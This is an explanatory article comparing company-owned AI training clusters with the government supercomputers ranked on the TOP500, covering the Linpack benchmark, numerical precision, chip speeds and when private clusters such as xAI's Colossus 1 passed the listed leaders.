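# How private AI training clusters outgrew the supercomputers on the TOP500 list

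## What the TOP500 ranks and what an AI training cluster is

The TOP500 is a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, which use thousands of processors together on one problem. It has come out twice a year since 1993. For most of that time, government laboratories and universities ran many of the top machines, mainly to simulate physical systems such as the atmosphere or the inside of a reactor. More recently, companies have built very large computers to train artificial intelligence (AI) models, including the ones behind chatbots. Most of these computers are not in the ranking. Comparing the two kinds of machine takes care because they do different arithmetic and their owners publish different figures.

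### The ranking and its benchmark

The TOP500 ranks machines by their speed on one test, High Performance Linpack (HPL). The program generates an n-by-n matrix of random numbers, in which each row represents a linear equation in n unknowns. It solves the equations by LU factorisation with partial pivoting, a systematic version of the elimination taught in school algebra. It splits the matrix into two triangular ones, swapping rows to limit rounding errors, and then works out the unknowns one after another. This takes about ⅔n³ additions and multiplications. Dividing that number by the running time gives the machine's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, and one exaflop/s is 10^18.

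Operators choose n. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends the largest matrix that fits in memory, with 80% of total memory as a rule of thumb. Eagle, a Microsoft machine that joined the list in November 2023, solved a system of 11,796,480 equations, according to its TOP500 entry. This required roughly 1.1 × 10^21 operations and took a little over half an hour. Eagle's speed on that run, 561.2 petaflop/s, is its Rmax, the best performance it has reached on HPL, which determines its rank. The list also gives each machine's Rpeak, a theoretical ceiling calculated from how many 64-bit additions and multiplications the processors could complete in a given time with no delays. Eagle's Rpeak is 846.8 petaflop/s, so its Rmax is 66% of its theoretical ceiling.

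To keep results comparable, the organisers restrict the method. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* rules out multiplication schemes that need fewer operations, such as Strassen's. All counted work must use 64-bit numbers. The rules also exclude programs that solve the equations in low precision and then refine the answer, and software that emulates floating-point arithmetic with integers. These last two bans have become more important because AI chips are fastest at the arithmetic they exclude.

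A machine normally gets onto the list when its owner or manufacturer submits a result, along with details of the site, processors and memory. The TOP500's organisers check a random sample of entries by contacting the sites. They reject any system that was built only to run Linpack or that cannot handle a range of scientific problems, and they have the final say on what to include. Entry is voluntary, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) points out, and nobody measures machines that are not submitted. China's LineShine, No. 1 in the November 2026 edition with 2.198 exaflop/s, is therefore the fastest machine with an accepted result, but not necessarily the fastest in the world.

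### Why the number of bits matters

A floating-point format stores each number in a fixed quantity of bits. Some of the bits (the exponent) set the number's magnitude, and others (the mantissa) hold its significant digits. The 64-bit format, FP64, stores π as 3.141592653589793. The common 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, both store it as 3.140625, an error of about 0.03%. In the more precise variant of the 8-bit format, FP8, the closest available values are 3.0 and 3.25, so π is rounded to 3.25, an error of about 3.5%.

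FP16 and BF16 divide their 16 bits differently. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (Agullo, Anzt and colleagues, 2026) describes BF16, which Google introduced, as the 32-bit format with most of its mantissa cut off. BF16 keeps the full range of the 32-bit format but has fewer digits of precision.

Most simulations of molecules, structures and fluids depend on FP64, according to *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024). A simulation typically advances in many small steps, each starting from the rounded output of the previous one, so errors can accumulate. Subtracting two nearly equal numbers can also lose accuracy, because the leading digits cancel and what remains may be mostly rounding error.

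Neural network training tolerates more rounding error. It adjusts a model's weights, often billions of numbers, in small steps, each estimated from a small sample of the training data. These estimates are already noisy, and moderate rounding adds comparatively little noise. Developers still use higher precision for some calculations. Dongarra and colleagues describe training that mixes FP8, 16-bit and 32-bit calculations, and the matrix hardware commonly multiplies 16-bit inputs but adds the products in 32 bits.

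Shorter numbers take less memory and circuitry, and chip designers have made heavy use of this. In 2017 Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores, which multiply two small blocks of numbers in one operation, while ordinary arithmetic units handle individual numbers. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so the gain for AI was large. On the V100, the first chip with Tensor Cores, the ordinary units ran 16-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 64-bit arithmetic, and the Tensor Cores raised that to sixteen times. The table gives the peak speeds of later chips, using figures from Nvidia for the 2026 Rubin chip and from Dongarra and colleagues for the rest.

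| Nvidia chip | 64-bit peak (teraflop/s) | 16-bit peak (teraflop/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 7.8 | 125 | 16 |
| A100 | 19.5 | 312 | 16 |
| H200 | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| B200 | 40 | 2,250 | 56 |
| Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 121 |

The ratio stayed almost flat for three generations because Nvidia gave the A100 and H200 matrix units for 64-bit work as well. It jumped with the B200, when 64-bit speed fell. Other recent chips are even slower at 64 bits. Nvidia's B300 reaches 1.3 teraflop/s and AMD's MI455X reaches 5, according to figures collected in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026).

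Specialists disagree about how much this loss matters to science. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) argues that 64-bit hardware is not indispensable, because software can emulate it by building 64-bit results from many low-precision multiplications. In a preliminary test by Dongarra and colleagues, several of whom work for Nvidia, emulation raised a B200's speed on HPL from 34.5 to 68.4 teraflop/s. The TOP500's rules would exclude that result because the emulation used 8-bit integers. Świrydowicz and colleagues, who work for AMD, profiled 47 configurations of eleven scientific applications and benchmarks. They concluded that emulation suits only programs dominated by large, dense matrix multiplications, which they put at less than 10% of high-performance computing. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, but the AMD team's point seems hard to dispute, because HPL is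 close to a best case for emulation and most simulation codes are quite different from it.

Eagle's lead over Japan's Fugaku depends on the precision at which they are compared. Fugaku, at the research institute RIKEN, scored 442 petaflop/s on HPL in 2020, so Eagle's 561 puts it only 27% ahead. At 8 bits, Pilz and colleagues give 2.9 × 10^19 operations per second for Eagle and 4.3 × 10^18 for Fugaku, a difference of almost a factor of seven. Fugaku runs on general-purpose processors without special low-precision hardware. Its peak speed only doubles each time the numbers halve in length, from 0.54 exaflop/s at 64 bits to 1.07 at 32 and 2.15 at 16, according to its manufacturer, Fujitsu. Eagle's HPL run used 14,400 Nvidia H100s, graphics processing units (GPUs) with Tensor Cores, which gain far more speed from shorter numbers.

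The HPL scores are not directly comparable with the 8-bit figures, because the scores are measurements and the 8-bit figures are theoretical peaks. Eagle's theoretical peak at 64 bits is 58% higher than Fugaku's. Pilz and colleagues label both 8-bit figures FP8, but Fugaku's counts integer operations. Fugaku is still far behind at 16 bits, where both machines do floating-point arithmetic. Eagle's 14,400 H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of about 14.2 exaflop/s, 6.6 times Fugaku's.

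### From chips to a cluster

An AI cluster is built from accelerators, which are chips with matrix units and very fast memory, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A server holds several accelerators, usually eight for Nvidia's H100, along with ordinary processors. Direct links join the accelerators inside a server, and a network of cables and switches joins the servers. In Nvidia's newest design, the tightly linked group has grown to a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. Each GPU can exchange 3 terabytes a second with the others in the rack, but only 0.45 terabytes a second over the network outside it.

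Pilz and colleagues count a system as an AI supercomputer if it can support the training of large models, stands on one contiguous campus, and has at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its day. A private AI cluster, in the same sense, is a company-owned group of AI chips on one campus, networked so they can train a large model together. A company's total chip count is a separate figure, usually much larger, because it covers many sites.

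The network matters because all the chips in a training run work on one model. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, processes different examples and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then average their results and apply the same update before starting the next step. A large model does not fit on a single chip. At 16 bits, 400 billion weights take up 800 gigabytes, which fills the memory of ten H100s before counting any working data. Engineers therefore also divide the model itself, placing different layers on different chips or splitting individual matrices between chips. Splitting matrices requires constant communication, so they tend to do it only within a server or rack. Since the groups usually wait for one another at every step, one slow or broken chip can hold up thousands of others.

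Serving users, or inference, has looser requirements than training. Each request needs only enough chips to hold one copy of the finished model, and requests are independent, so an operator can spread them across many sites. Developers use their chips for research, training and inference, as the research group Epoch AI describes in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers*. A campus's chip count is therefore an upper limit on what a training run there could use, and the actual run at any given moment may be much smaller.

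### Chips, FLOP/s and megawatts

Private clusters can be compared with listed supercomputers by number of chips, FLOP/s at a stated precision, and electrical power in megawatts. Chip counts are often the easiest of these to find but the hardest to compare. For example, Fugaku has 158,976 processors, eleven times the number of H100s in Eagle's run, but its peak FLOP/s is lower at 64-, 16- and 8-bit precision.

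Most FLOP/s figures for AI clusters are calculated. For its database, *AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of chips by the speed of each chip wherever the owner or the press has not reported a total. The result resembles Rpeak, so comparing it with another machine's Rmax overstates the cluster's relative speed. The chip speeds on manufacturers' data sheets can also mislead. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 teraflop/s for 16-bit work, which assumes that the chip can skip a regular pattern of zeros in the data. Without that assumption, the speed is half as much, about 989 teraflop/s.

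Power is a useful measure because it is the same physical quantity for every kind of chip. However, some published figures cover only the computers and their network (IT power), while others cover the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses (facility power).

Because companies mix several generations of chips, analysts often convert a site's capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. The conversion depends on precision too. For matrix work, one Rubin GPU is worth about half an H100 at 64 bits, four at 16 bits and nearly nine at 8 bits. Nvidia's specification for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin GPUs, with a combined 160 exaflop/s at 16 bits. That is roughly 160,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits, 350,000 at 8 bits and 20,000 at 64 bits, the precision the TOP500 uses.

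## The government machines: TOP500 results and new orders

Five machines have held first place on the TOP500 since 2018, all of them at public institutions. Three belong to the US Department of Energy, and the others are at Japan's RIKEN and the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi, China. Companies such as IBM, Fujitsu and HPE (Hewlett Packard Enterprise) built most of the hardware, but the institutions decide what runs on it. The machines' TOP500 scores are the official record for comparison with private clusters.

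### Five machines at No. 1

The table gives each machine's Rmax when it first reached the top and the best score its operators have obtained since.

| Machine | Reached No. 1 | Institution | Main chips | First Rmax (exaflop/s, 64-bit) | Best Rmax (exaflop/s, 64-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | June 2018 | US Department of Energy, Oak Ridge | IBM Power9 CPUs, Nvidia V100 GPUs | 0.122 | 0.149 |
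| Fugaku | June 2020 | RIKEN, Kobe | Fujitsu A64FX CPUs | 0.416 | 0.442 |
| Frontier | June 2022 | US Department of Energy, Oak Ridge | AMD CPUs, AMD MI250X GPUs | 1.102 | 1.353 |
| El Capitan | November 2024 | US Department of Energy, Livermore | AMD MI300A, a CPU and GPU in one package | 1.742 | 1.809 |
| LineShine | June 2026 | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen | LX2 CPUs | 2.198 | 2.198 |

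Operators can rerun the benchmark after completing or tuning a machine, so most machines' best scores are higher than their first. From Summit's first result to LineShine's, the leading score rose 18-fold in eight years, doubling slightly faster than every two years. But the gains from one leader to the next have been shrinking. Fugaku's first score was 2.8 times Summit's best, and Frontier's was 2.5 times Fugaku's best. El Capitan's first score was only 29% above Frontier's best, and LineShine leads El Capitan by about 21%.

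Frontier and El Capitan are both HPE machines, and HPE (2025) counted eight consecutive lists, up to November 2025, with one of its systems at No. 1. LineShine ended that run in its first appearance on the list. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes it as the first Chinese system to lead since 2017 and the first machine to sustain more than two exaflop/s on HPL using only CPUs. *全CPU架构,中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), a report from the Chinese news site Guancha, explains that US export controls prevented the Shenzhen centre from using American GPUs.

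LineShine's LX2 processors differ greatly from ordinary CPUs. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) reports that each has 304 working cores on two pieces of silicon, with 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in the same package. Each also has built-in units for matrix arithmetic, like a GPU, according to *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026). Cozma gives the LX2's 64-bit peak as 60.3 teraflop/s, close to the 67 of an Nvidia H200 and well above the 40 of the newer B200. LineShine's listed core count implies 45,360 of these processors, and their combined peak of 2.735 exaflop/s matches the Rpeak on the list.

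LineShine gains much less speed than GPU machines from lower numerical precision, which TOP500 attributes to its lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators. Its users mostly do work for which HPL was already a reasonable guide. Ma reports 22 applications that each ran on more than ten million cores, including one that calculated the behaviour of 200 million silicon atoms from basic physics. LineShine also leads on HPCG, a companion benchmark that depends more on moving data through memory, with 22.0 petaflop/s. That is 1% of its HPL score, and El Capitan's proportion is about the same, so Rmax can overestimate useful speed even for scientific codes.

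### What a listed score establishes

Rmax is the speed measured during one completed calculation on specified hardware, with all the processors working together. It is much stronger evidence of performance than a chip count, because machines differ in how much of their theoretical speed they reach. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives El Capitan a theoretical peak, or Rpeak, of 2.821 exaflop/s and LineShine 2.736. LineShine still ranks above El Capitan because it reached 80% of its peak, while El Capitan reached 64%.

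Aurora, at the Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, has a theoretical peak 61% higher than that of JUPITER Booster in Jülich, Germany, but their measured scores are almost identical, at 1.012 and 1.000 exaflop/s. An estimate based on hardware specifications would have greatly overstated Aurora's lead. The same caution applies to private clusters, for which a theoretical peak is often the only figure available.

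However, a listed score can become outdated. JUPITER reached exactly one exaflop/s only after its operators finished installing it, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), and until then the ranking reflected only part of the machine. Microsoft's Eagle still has the score from its original 2023 run, and the list would not show whether the company has since enlarged it, divided it or given it other work. Entries can also be incomplete, and Eagle's has no power figure.

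The list's more serious limitation is that it omits machines nobody submits, including government machines as well as those owned by companies. In November 2025, when JUPITER became the fourth listed system to reach one exaflop/s, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several machines of that class that it did not submit. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) also names an American centre that does not submit, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. Some of the centres that do not submit still run HPL to test new equipment, but keep the results private.

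The number of Chinese systems on the list fell from 227 in November 2019, according to CDRinfo, to 18 in November 2026, so LineShine reached the top when most of the country's other machines had disappeared from the list. Chinese computing capacity is still growing, however. Xie Cun, an official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, put the country's "intelligent computing" capacity at 2,592 exaflop/s at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, as Ma reports. The precision was not given, and Chinese totals of this kind usually refer to 16-bit arithmetic, so the figure cannot be compared with HPL scores. But even LineShine's best mixed-precision result, 7.92 exaflop/s, is only 0.3% of that total.

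### Company-owned machines in the ranking

Some companies do submit results, and three of their machines were in the top ten in 2026. These are some of the company systems on the June 2026 list, with TOP500's figures.

| Machine | Company | Rank | Rmax (petaflop/s, 64-bit) | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPC7 | Eni, Italy | 6 | 571.5 | AMD MI300A |
| Eagle | Microsoft, US | 7 | 561.2 | Nvidia H100 |
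| HPC6 | Eni, Italy | 8 | 477.9 | AMD MI250X |
| CHIE-4 | SoftBank, Japan | 21 | 135.4 | Nvidia B200 |
| Portage | HPE, US | 85 | 24.5 | AMD MI300A |
| SSC-24 Energy Module | Samsung, South Korea | 364 | 3.8 | Nvidia H100 |

Eagle has come closest to the top, entering at No. 3 in November 2023 behind Frontier and Aurora. Its score has not changed since, but newer machines had pushed it down to No. 5 by November 2025 and No. 7 by June 2026. It is part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and is the only machine in the top ten that belongs to a large AI or cloud company.

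Eni is an oil and gas company, but its two systems closely resemble government machines. HPC6 uses the same GPUs as Frontier, and HPC7 has the same architecture as El Capitan. The Italian state also effectively controls Eni through a stake of roughly 30%, held mostly by the public lender Cassa Depositi e Prestiti. If partly state-owned companies are left out, Eagle is the only private machine in the top ten.

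Nvidia has submitted several of its own clusters, which it uses for research and to demonstrate its products. Selene reached No. 5 in November 2020 with 63 petaflop/s, and Eos entered at No. 9 in November 2023 with 121 petaflop/s. SoftBank's CHIE-4 entered at No. 17 in November 2025. It was the largest new machine on that list, which The Next Platform called the weakest for new machines since its analyses began in June 2024.

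SoftBank submitted its CHIE-4 cluster to the TOP500, but the list's 64-bit ranking gives a poor idea of the machine's capacity for AI. The TOP500 counts each GPU's internal processing blocks as cores, and the total in CHIE-4's entry corresponds to 4,088 B200s in 511 servers. Each GPU therefore contributed about 33 teraflop/s to the HPL score. CHIE-4's score is less than a third of Fugaku's, but its GPUs have a combined 16-bit peak of about 9.2 exaflop/s, more than four times Fugaku's.

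By the same arithmetic, a company needs little hardware to get onto the list. In November 2026 the machine in 500th place scored 2.857 petaflop/s, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), a Russian trade report. At CHIE-4's rate, about 86 B200s, or eleven servers, would match that score. Matching the combined score of all 500 machines, 19.57 exaflop/s, would take roughly 590,000 B200s.

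### A record low for new entries

The top ten machines in November 2026 were the same as in June, in the same order. Only 27 of the 500 systems (5.4%) were new, the lowest share in the list's history, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), which draws on the organisers' announcement. TOP500 (2026) calls this a record "by a wide margin".

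The list's combined performance rose by 4.4% in the six months to November, after growing by 25% in the previous six, from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflop/s. LineShine alone accounted for almost three fifths of that earlier increase. The largest newcomer in November was HANGANG, at South Korea's KISTI research institute, which ranked 12th at 342.6 petaflop/s. The number of systems above 100 petaflop/s rose from 25 to 27, in line with the arrival of HANGANG and one American machine, Lux.

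*TOP500新增28套超算*, an analysis on the Chinese finance portal Eastmoney (东方财富网), gives the fullest breakdown of the new entries. It counts 28 new systems and acknowledges that the organisers count 27. By its count, research institutions and universities own 24, government bodies two and industry two. Most use the same hardware that AI companies buy. Of the 28, 23 have accelerators and half have Nvidia's Blackwell chips, mainly B200s. But they are small compared with the machines at the top of the list, and only five ranked in the top 100.

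The number of industry systems on the whole list fell from 258 in November 2021 to 146 in November 2026. The machines that dropped out were ageing general-purpose clusters, not AI clusters. Of the 28 that left in November 2026, 24 had no accelerators, and most of those ran on Intel processors released between 2017 and 2019. Seventeen of the 28 belonged to industry, and half were in China. On average, the 28 had spent more than five years on the list. Large AI clusters, with a few exceptions such as Eagle, had never joined it.

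The TOP500's organisers attribute the lack of newcomers to more and more new hardware going into large AI clusters, according to 翁, who relays their remarks from the trade publication Network World. They infer that growth has shifted to "AI factories", an industry term for data centres that train and run AI models, and from capability systems, which are built to solve the largest single problems, to capacity systems, which handle many smaller jobs. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) also links the record low to AI data centres absorbing new equipment.

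The first part of this explanation is plausible, because AI companies and supercomputing centres compete for the same accelerators, memory and electricity. The distinction between capability and capacity fits less well. Answering users' requests is capacity work, but a large training run uses thousands of chips for one tightly connected calculation, which is what capability systems were built for.

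Turnover and performance growth on the list were also slowing long before AI clusters became large. Both had already weakened around 2008, according to The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm*, which attributes the loss of performance growth to the end of Dennard scaling. Under Dennard scaling, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so chips could run faster within the same power budget. The Next Platform (2015) found that growth over the preceding two years was at an all-time low and that far fewer systems than usual had been replaced. TOP500 (2020) announced the fewest new entries since the project began, and the list's total performance had grown by 9% in six months.

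There seem to be two overlapping trends in the recent numbers. 东方财富网 counted 153 newcomers in November 2018 but only 39 in June 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the AI boom that followed cannot have caused most of the fall. The count recovered to 54 in November 2024, then fell to 43 in June 2026 and 28 in November. Competition from AI factories is a reasonable explanation for this last decline, but one very quiet list is weak evidence of a lasting change, especially as governments have several large machines on order.

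### What governments have ordered

Lux, the new American entry on the November 2026 list, is the first of these machines to appear. It entered at No. 14 with 220.8 petaflop/s. The system is at Oak Ridge and combines AMD processors with AMD's MI355X accelerators. A $1 billion deal between AMD and the Department of Energy covers Lux and Discovery, a larger machine for the same laboratory (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). The partners planned to deliver Discovery in 2028 and open it to users in 2029. HPE has the contract to build both systems, according to DataCenterNews Asia Pacific.

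The financing differs from that of an ordinary government supercomputer. An official said when the deal was announced in October 2025 that the department would host the computers, the companies would supply the machines and the capital, and the two sides would share the computing time. Oracle's cloud business is also a partner in Lux. Some of the capacity of a "government" entry on the list may therefore be available to private companies.

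Also in October 2025, the department, Nvidia and Oracle announced a bigger plan of the same kind for Argonne. It includes Equinox, with 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, and Solstice, with 100,000. Industry is to contribute to the investment. The partners expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026 but gave no date for Solstice. Neither was among the top 14 machines on the November 2026 list, but entry is voluntary, so Equinox may be running anyway.

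The announcement put the two systems' combined speed at 2,200 exaflop/s of "AI performance". That is 20 petaflop/s per GPU, a rate that Blackwell chips reach only when they use 4-bit numbers and can skip zeros. At 16 bits, without skipping zeros, 110,000 B200s would have a peak of about 248 exaflop/s.

Solstice's place in a 64-bit ranking would depend on which Blackwell chip the partners install. With B200s running at CHIE-4's rate per GPU, its 100,000 GPUs would score about 3.3 exaflop/s, about 50% more than LineShine. With the later B300, which Nvidia designed almost entirely for low precision, its theoretical 64-bit peak would be 0.13 exaflop/s, slightly below the measured score of CHIE-4, which has 4% as many GPUs. With B300s, Solstice could be one of the most powerful public AI machines in the world and still rank outside the top 20, unless the rules changed to allow emulation.

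These projects are part of a wider American policy. In November 2025 the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, which 翁 describes as a programme to use the supercomputers of national laboratories and private companies for AI and scientific research. The following month the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. The Genesis Mission combines computing resources, so it has no single machine that could appear on the TOP500. If it gives researchers time on company clusters, it will increase the computing power available for public science but not the power of listed government systems.

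Europe's main public buyer is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers together. All of its operational machines were on the June 2026 list, according to *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). JUPITER is the largest, followed by LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy.

The EU's planned "AI gigafactories" would be much bigger. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four of them, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and in April it raised the number to as many as five. They would be public-private partnerships. Under the Commission's July 2025 proposal, the EU would pay at most 17% of the capital cost of a site's computing equipment, and participating governments would have to at least match the EU's contribution. If governments only matched it, private investors would have to pay about two thirds.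 No gigafactory was among the leading machines on the November 2026 list.

Partnerships like these make it harder to divide machines into public and private, and they also exist outside the United States and the EU. The Canadian telecommunications company TELUS runs what it calls a sovereign AI factory, which DataCenterNews Asia Pacific describes as the country's fastest supercomputer, at 22.7 petaflop/s. It serves both public bodies and businesses. A ministry in Kazakhstan operates a similar system, Alem.Cloud, for government services, universities and start-ups. China's only new entry in November 2026 came from the cloud division of China Telecom, a state-owned company.

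Most of the machines on record are still clearly either government or private. The Department of Energy owns and allocates El Capitan, and Microsoft owns and allocates Eagle. Lux and Solstice are harder to classify, because a laboratory can house a machine that companies have paid for and partly use. The site named on the TOP500 does not reliably show who controls such systems. Control depends on who owns the chips and how the partners divide the computing time.

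## Company chip counts: when private clusters passed the listed leaders

Multiplying a private cluster's announced chip count by each chip's peak speed, excluding gains from skipping zeros, gives the cluster's theoretical peak. Calculating the same figure for government machines allows a reasonably even comparison, which can be used to find when private clusters passed them.

In March 2024, Meta announced the first private cluster with a published chip count to pass the TOP500 leader at 16-bit precision. Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI brought to 100,000 chips in September 2024, was the first such cluster to pass every machine on the list. Microsoft and Google may both have done so earlier, at sites whose chip counts they did not announce.

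### The government machines at 16 bits

| Machine | Chips | 16-bit peak per chip (teraflop/s) | Total 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 27,648 Nvidia V100 | 125 | 3.5 |
| Fugaku | 158,976 Fujitsu A64FX | 13.5 | 2.15 |
| Frontier | 39,424 AMD MI250X | 383 | 15.1 |
| Aurora | 63,744 Intel Max 1550 | 458 | 29.2 |
| El Capitan | AMD MI300A | see below | about 44 |

A footnote by Pilz and colleagues gives Summit's total as 35 exaflop/s. This looks ten times too high, because their main text says that Colossus 1, at 200 exaflop/s, is more than 50 times as fast as Summit.

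Frontier's chip count comes from *Towards exascale fully relativistic pseudopotential density functional theory calculations* (2026), which describes 9,856 nodes with four MI250X accelerators each. The machine may have been slightly smaller in 2022 and 2023, which matters for one near tie below.

Aurora is difficult to rank because published figures imply different peak speeds for its GPUs. *Aurora* (2025), a paper on the machine's design, gives 63,744 GPUs. Intel lists 128 cores for this type of GPU, each capable of 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle. At 1.6 GHz, that makes 839 teraflop/s per GPU and 53.5 exaflop/s for the whole machine, which would put Aurora ahead of El Capitan. However, *AERIS* (2025), a paper on an AI weather model trained on Aurora, gives a peak of 458 teraflop/s per GPU. It describes GPUs with 896 execution units instead of 1,024, equivalent to 112 cores, which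 would deliver that speed at about 1 GHz.

Measurements support the lower figure. *Single node "GPU-Peak" benchmarks*, from ALCF, the Argonne centre that runs Aurora, reports that a node with six GPUs reached 2,645 teraflop/s when multiplying BF16 matrices, or 441 per GPU. Half a GPU running alone reached 273, or 546 for a whole GPU, so the chips seem to slow down when they all work at once. The Next Platform also reported that Intel rates Aurora's GPUs at 61% of the standalone chip's 64-bit peak. Applying the same ratio at 16 bits would give about 33 exaflop/s for the machine.

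A realistic peak for Aurora is therefore between 29 and 35 exaflop/s, and the machine probably cannot reach its nominal 53.5. The table's figure of 29.2 is close to a measured speed, while the figures for Nvidia's chips are theoretical, so the comparison slightly favours the private clusters.

El Capitan's total comes from Pilz and colleagues, who put the machine's performance at 22% of Colossus 1's. This implies about 44 exaflop/s, roughly 16 times El Capitan's theoretical 64-bit peak. The figure is plausible because Nvidia's chips had about the same ratio until the B200.

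### Private clusters from 2020 to 2025

The next table gives the same calculation for the company machines. The last column is each total divided by the 16-bit peak of the machine that was No. 1 on the TOP500 at the time.

| Date | Cluster | Chips | 16-bit peak per chip (teraflop/s) | Total 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | Relative to listed leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Microsoft, for OpenAI | 10,000 V100 | 125 | 1.25 | 0.36 × Summit |
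| 2022 | Microsoft, for GPT-4 | 20,000–25,000 A100 (estimates) | 312 | 6.2–7.8 | 0.4–0.5 × Frontier |
| May 2023 | Google A3 (upper limit, several sites) | 26,000 H100 | 989 | 25.7 | 1.7 × Frontier |
| Nov 2023 | Microsoft Eagle | 14,400 H100 | 989 | 14.2 | 0.94 × Frontier |
| Mar 2024 | Meta, each of two clusters | 24,576 H100 | 989 | 24.3 | 1.6 × Frontier |
| Sept 2024 | xAI Colossus 1 | 100,000 H100 | 989 | 98.9 | 6.6 × Frontier |
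| Feb 2025 | xAI Colossus 1 | 200,000 H100 and H200 | 989 | 198 | 4.5 × El Capitan |

### Microsoft's machines for OpenAI

In May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer built for OpenAI, with more than 285,000 CPU cores and 10,000 GPUs. Microsoft said it would have ranked in the top five on the TOP500. The Register's *Microsoft claims it has spun up a top-five AI supercomputer* (2020) pointed out that Microsoft would not reveal the full specifications. The announcement did not name the type of GPU, but Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers*, a collection of the company's public statements, identifies the chips as V100s.

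The top-five claim is plausible. Summit also used V100s, and its best HPL score works out to 5.4 teraflop/s per GPU. At that rate, 10,000 V100s would have scored about 54 petaflop/s. Frontera, the Texas machine in fifth place, scored 38 petaflop/s, according to The Register. But Microsoft never submitted a result, as Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Azure, later acknowledged. Its machine was also well short of the leader, Summit. It had 36% as many V100s, so it was about 36% as fast at every precision.

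Microsoft's next machine for OpenAI trained GPT-4, but its size is less certain because OpenAI kept the details secret. *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) relied on unnamed sources. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) put the cluster at about 20,000 A100s, with a 16-bit peak of 6.28 exaflop/s. A figure of 25,000 also circulates widely, but as a rumour.

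In October 2026, Lockwood noticed 19,200 used A100s for sale on eBay that may have been part of the machine. A component in the listing showed that the chips came from Microsoft, and Lockwood suggests they may have belonged to a supercomputer the company ran in Iowa in 2022 and 2023. The number is close to the lower estimate for GPT-4, but nothing in the listing connects the chips to that model. The listing's text also describes only 1,200 servers, half the number needed for 19,200 GPUs.

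With either estimate, the GPT-4 cluster had roughly twice Summit's 16-bit peak and about half of Frontier's, so whether it passed the listed leader depends on whether it started work before Frontier. Kevin Scott, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, said only that the company delivered the GPT-4 system in 2022. Frontier joined the TOP500 in June of that year, replacing Fugaku as No. 1. If OpenAI was already using its cluster in the spring, the cluster was briefly about three times as fast as Fugaku at the precision used for AI. This would be the earliest defensible date for a crossing, but Frontier would have reversed it within months.

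Meta was at a similar level. Its AI Research SuperCluster, which the company first described in 2022, had 16,000 A100s. That makes 5.0 exaflop/s at 16 bits, a third of Frontier's peak.

### Google's offer and Eagle in 2023

Nvidia's H100 is more than three times as fast as the A100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so clusters of the new chips could challenge Frontier with far fewer processors. In May 2023, Google's *Announcing A3 supercomputers with NVIDIA H100 GPUs, purpose-built for AI* (Kim and Kleban, 2023) advertised up to 26 exaflop/s of "AI performance" without stating the precision. Data Center Dynamics reported that the service could grow to 26,000 H100s, whose combined 16-bit peak is 25.7 exaflop/s. Google's figure therefore seems to be an ordinary 16-bit peak, not a higher one based on 8-bit arithmetic or skipping zeros.

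On paper this was 70% above Frontier, which would mean that private clusters passed the listed leaders in May 2023. But A3 was a rental product still in private preview, and 26 exaflop/s was its maximum scale. Data Center Dynamics also noted that the total pooled resources from several facilities, so it did not describe a single cluster on one campus. The announcement also doesn't show that 26,000 chips were running.

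Eagle is much better documented, because Microsoft ran HPL on it for the November 2023 list. Lockwood says it had 1,800 servers with eight H100s each. Their combined 16-bit peak of 14.2 exaflop/s is 6% below Frontier's 15.1. If Frontier had 9,300 working nodes at the time instead of the 9,856 reported later, the two machines' 16-bit peaks were about the same. At 64 bits, Eagle's measured speed was about half of Frontier's.

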